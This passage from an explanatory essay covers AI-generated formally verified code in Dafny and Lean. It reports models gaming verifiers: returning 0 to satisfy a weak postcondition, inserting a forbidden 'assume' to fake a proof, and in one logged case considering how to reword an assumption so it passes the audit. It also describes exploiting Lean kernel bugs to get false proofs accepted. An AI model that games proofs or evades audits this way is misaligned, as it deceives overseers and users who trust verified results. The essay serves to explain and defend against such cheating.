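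A weak specification can do more damage when developers use a verifier to train a model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained a small open model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. Each program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received 0 if the model had changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used certain commands that bypass verification.

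On 265 validation problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the logged answers to five of these problems and found that some programs had verified without solving the problem. In the Cowbell Packing problem, the postcondition required only a result of at least 0, so the model's program earned the full reward by returning 0 for every input. This contract came with the benchmark, and the model hadn't weakened it.

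Tan calls this specification hacking, and also applies the term to a problem about the area of a farm. The specification for that problem included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called that function. This defeats the purpose of the exercise, but it is a much less serious failure than always returning 0, because the program returns the right area.

Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from empty contracts. Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful to their descriptions, revealed little of the answer and were not trivial. On these tasks, a new training run raised the share of programs that verified from 9.7% to 31.1%, and this time the model could read the verifier's errors and try again. The final figure is lower than the earlier run's, but since both the tasks and the method had changed,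 the difference doesn't measure how much hacking the filter removed.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

Tan's reward blocked the most direct ways to cheat a verifier. To get the faulty `Split` through, an agent could delete the postcondition about the sum, or put this line at the end of the method:

```dafny
assume Sum(shares) == total;
```

Dafny then accepts the sum without proof and can prove the rest. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a training reward that gives the model no benefit from either trick. The reward also gives partial credit for unfinished proofs, because their training method compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails and earns nothing, the model cannot learn which one came closest.

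The model writes code and a proof for a fixed specification, and can consult the verifier for up to 20 turns. Before it starts, the system counts the proof obligations in five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If category c has N obligations and the verifier reports e failures, the model earns this fraction for it:

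r = max(0, N − e) / N

The partial credit, Ω, is a weighted average of these fractions over the categories the task uses. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. The system fixes the counts in advance, so the model can't earn credit by adding trivially true invariants.

An audit then compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for assumptions that the model has added. The score is Ω, minus 1 if the specification changed, minus 3 if the proof contains a forbidden assumption, plus 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit. An attempt that never submits anything scores −1.5. If the three postconditions were the only obligations for `split`, the scores would be:

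| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Corrected function with a complete proof | 3 |
| Faulty function, with the sum left unproved | 0.67 |
| Faulty function, with the postcondition about the sum deleted | 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| Faulty function, with the sum assumed | −2 |

The verifier would accept the faulty function after either trick, but the model earns more by leaving the proof unfinished.

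Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model with this reward. The trained model produced verified code for 93.5% of tasks held out from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, up from 66.1% before training. Training with a pass-or-fail reward in the same setup raised the share to only 71.0%, and training the model to imitate correct solutions lowered it to 53.2%.

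The 93.5% figure is somewhat inflated. The researchers saved several versions of the model and reported the one that scored best on the same 124 held-out tasks, though they chose the versions for the other methods in the same way. The model also had help from a second model trained only to write proof annotations. Without the second model, the best result was 88.7%.

Early in training on DafnyBench, the audit rejected 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on the model, because models rewrote specifications they had been told not to change. For the largest model, the rejection rate later fell almost to zero.

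In one logged attempt, no program could satisfy the specification. The model worked this out and added an assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. After the audit penalised the submission, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The system gave the model no way to report an impossible task. A reporting tool like the one Gomez tested on broken unit tests might have given it a better option.

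The audit can detect any change to the specification, because the system has the correct version to compare against. It is less reliable at catching forbidden commands, because it searches only for those on its list and would miss any others. The audit also can't improve a weak specification. It would accept the program that returns 0 in Cowbell Packing, because that program doesn't change the specification or make any assumptions.

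Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much can go wrong outside the verified code. For each of 109 issues in real Python projects, the model had to submit a patch and a separate verified program with the required behaviour. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the separate programs verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the projects' hidden tests.

### Bugs outside the verified code

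A proof also depends on its trusted base, the software we assume is correct. In Lean, this includes the kernel that checks the proof, the compiler, and the runtime (the support code that every Lean program uses while it runs).

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, the verified Lean version of zlib that de Moura presents as a model for future software. For the test, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on a program it believed to be correct. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors.

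In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere:

- Lean's runtime reserved too little memory when a program asked for an enormous array. It added a few bytes to the requested size, and the sum was too large for the computer's number format, so it wrapped round to a tiny number. The program could then write past the end of the reserved space. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time.
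- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size written in the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The project had no theorems about the archive reader, so the crash reflects a gap in what people chose to verify. More proofs about lean-zip would not have revealed the runtime bug, because all of them assume that the runtime works.

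The clean result for the verified code is good evidence that it handles memory safely, but weaker evidence that it compresses data correctly, since the tools looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean also prevents many memory errors in programs without proofs, so the theorems don't fully explain the result. Still, the test suggests that it is sensible to use fuzzing alongside proof to test the complete program, including the unverified parts.

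### A false proof that the kernel accepted

A bug in the kernel is potentially worse, because it can make a false theorem look proved. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was false.

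According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug arose because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of data-type definition. Lean normally checks that part before the definition reaches the kernel, but the disproof used a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The Lean team produced a fix within an hour.

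A proof of "false" is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent could have used this bug to "prove" that the faulty `split` pays out every cent, without changing the specification or adding an obvious assumption.

Lean's recommended defence against dishonest proofs is a tool called comparator. It exports the proof as plain data, confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy, and checks the proof separately from any program that came with it. This stops many tricks, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug could be exploited even with comparator.

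An independent checker adds further protection by checking the same proofs with a separate program, ideally one that shares none of the kernel's code. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's bug. Kumar's disproof still passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had already fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied the design of that part of the kernel. Luu's agents had the same problem when they tested a program against a second copy of the same code.

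Checking with nanoda therefore still worked for anyone who had the latest version. But two checkers protect less against an agent than against accidents. Two rare bugs are unlikely to affect the same honest proof, while an agent trying to get a false proof past both checkers can search for a bug in each and use the two together, as the Collatz disproof did.

Other bugs appeared in the same few months. Patrick Hulin found one in the kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't affect comparator (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). In August, *Lean 4.33.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced more kernel and runtime fixes and encouraged everyone on an older version to upgrade. According to The Lean Language Reference, some kernel bugs affect comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda.

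Code outside the kernel also has to be correct. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a bug in a function outside the kernel that extracts part of a string.

These bugs are a smaller risk for most teams than a weak specification. Exploiting the kernel took an unusual construction, and the developers fixed the Collatz bug soon after learning of it. An agent needs no special skill to satisfy a postcondition that accepts 0. The risk from checker bugs grows if AI developers train models on Lean proofs, because training would reward a model for using any bug it happened to find.

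### A bet on the next false proof

After the Collatz disproof, two specialists publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof would mislead experts for at least 48 hours. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it and take at least that long to discover that it exploits a bug or proves something subtly different from its stated claim. The Collatz disproof would not have counted, because reviewers could see the cheat.

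The specialist who expects this has used and researched formal methods for about eight years. Companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, and such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. As models improve, they may find more obscure bugs and hide them better in very long proofs.

The other specialist, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel often fails elsewhere. For example, the faulty Collatz definition, if written as ordinary Lean code, produces an error before it reaches the kernel. A text search can also often find the distinctive operations these tricks need.

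Both arguments concern proofs that attract expert attention, such as a claimed solution to a famous problem. A proof that a flatmates' app splits bills correctly probably won't get that attention. The app's team could instead run comparator with an up-to-date independent checker, and reject any proof that sends definitions directly to the kernel. An agent can prove a function like `split` correct without sending definitions that way.
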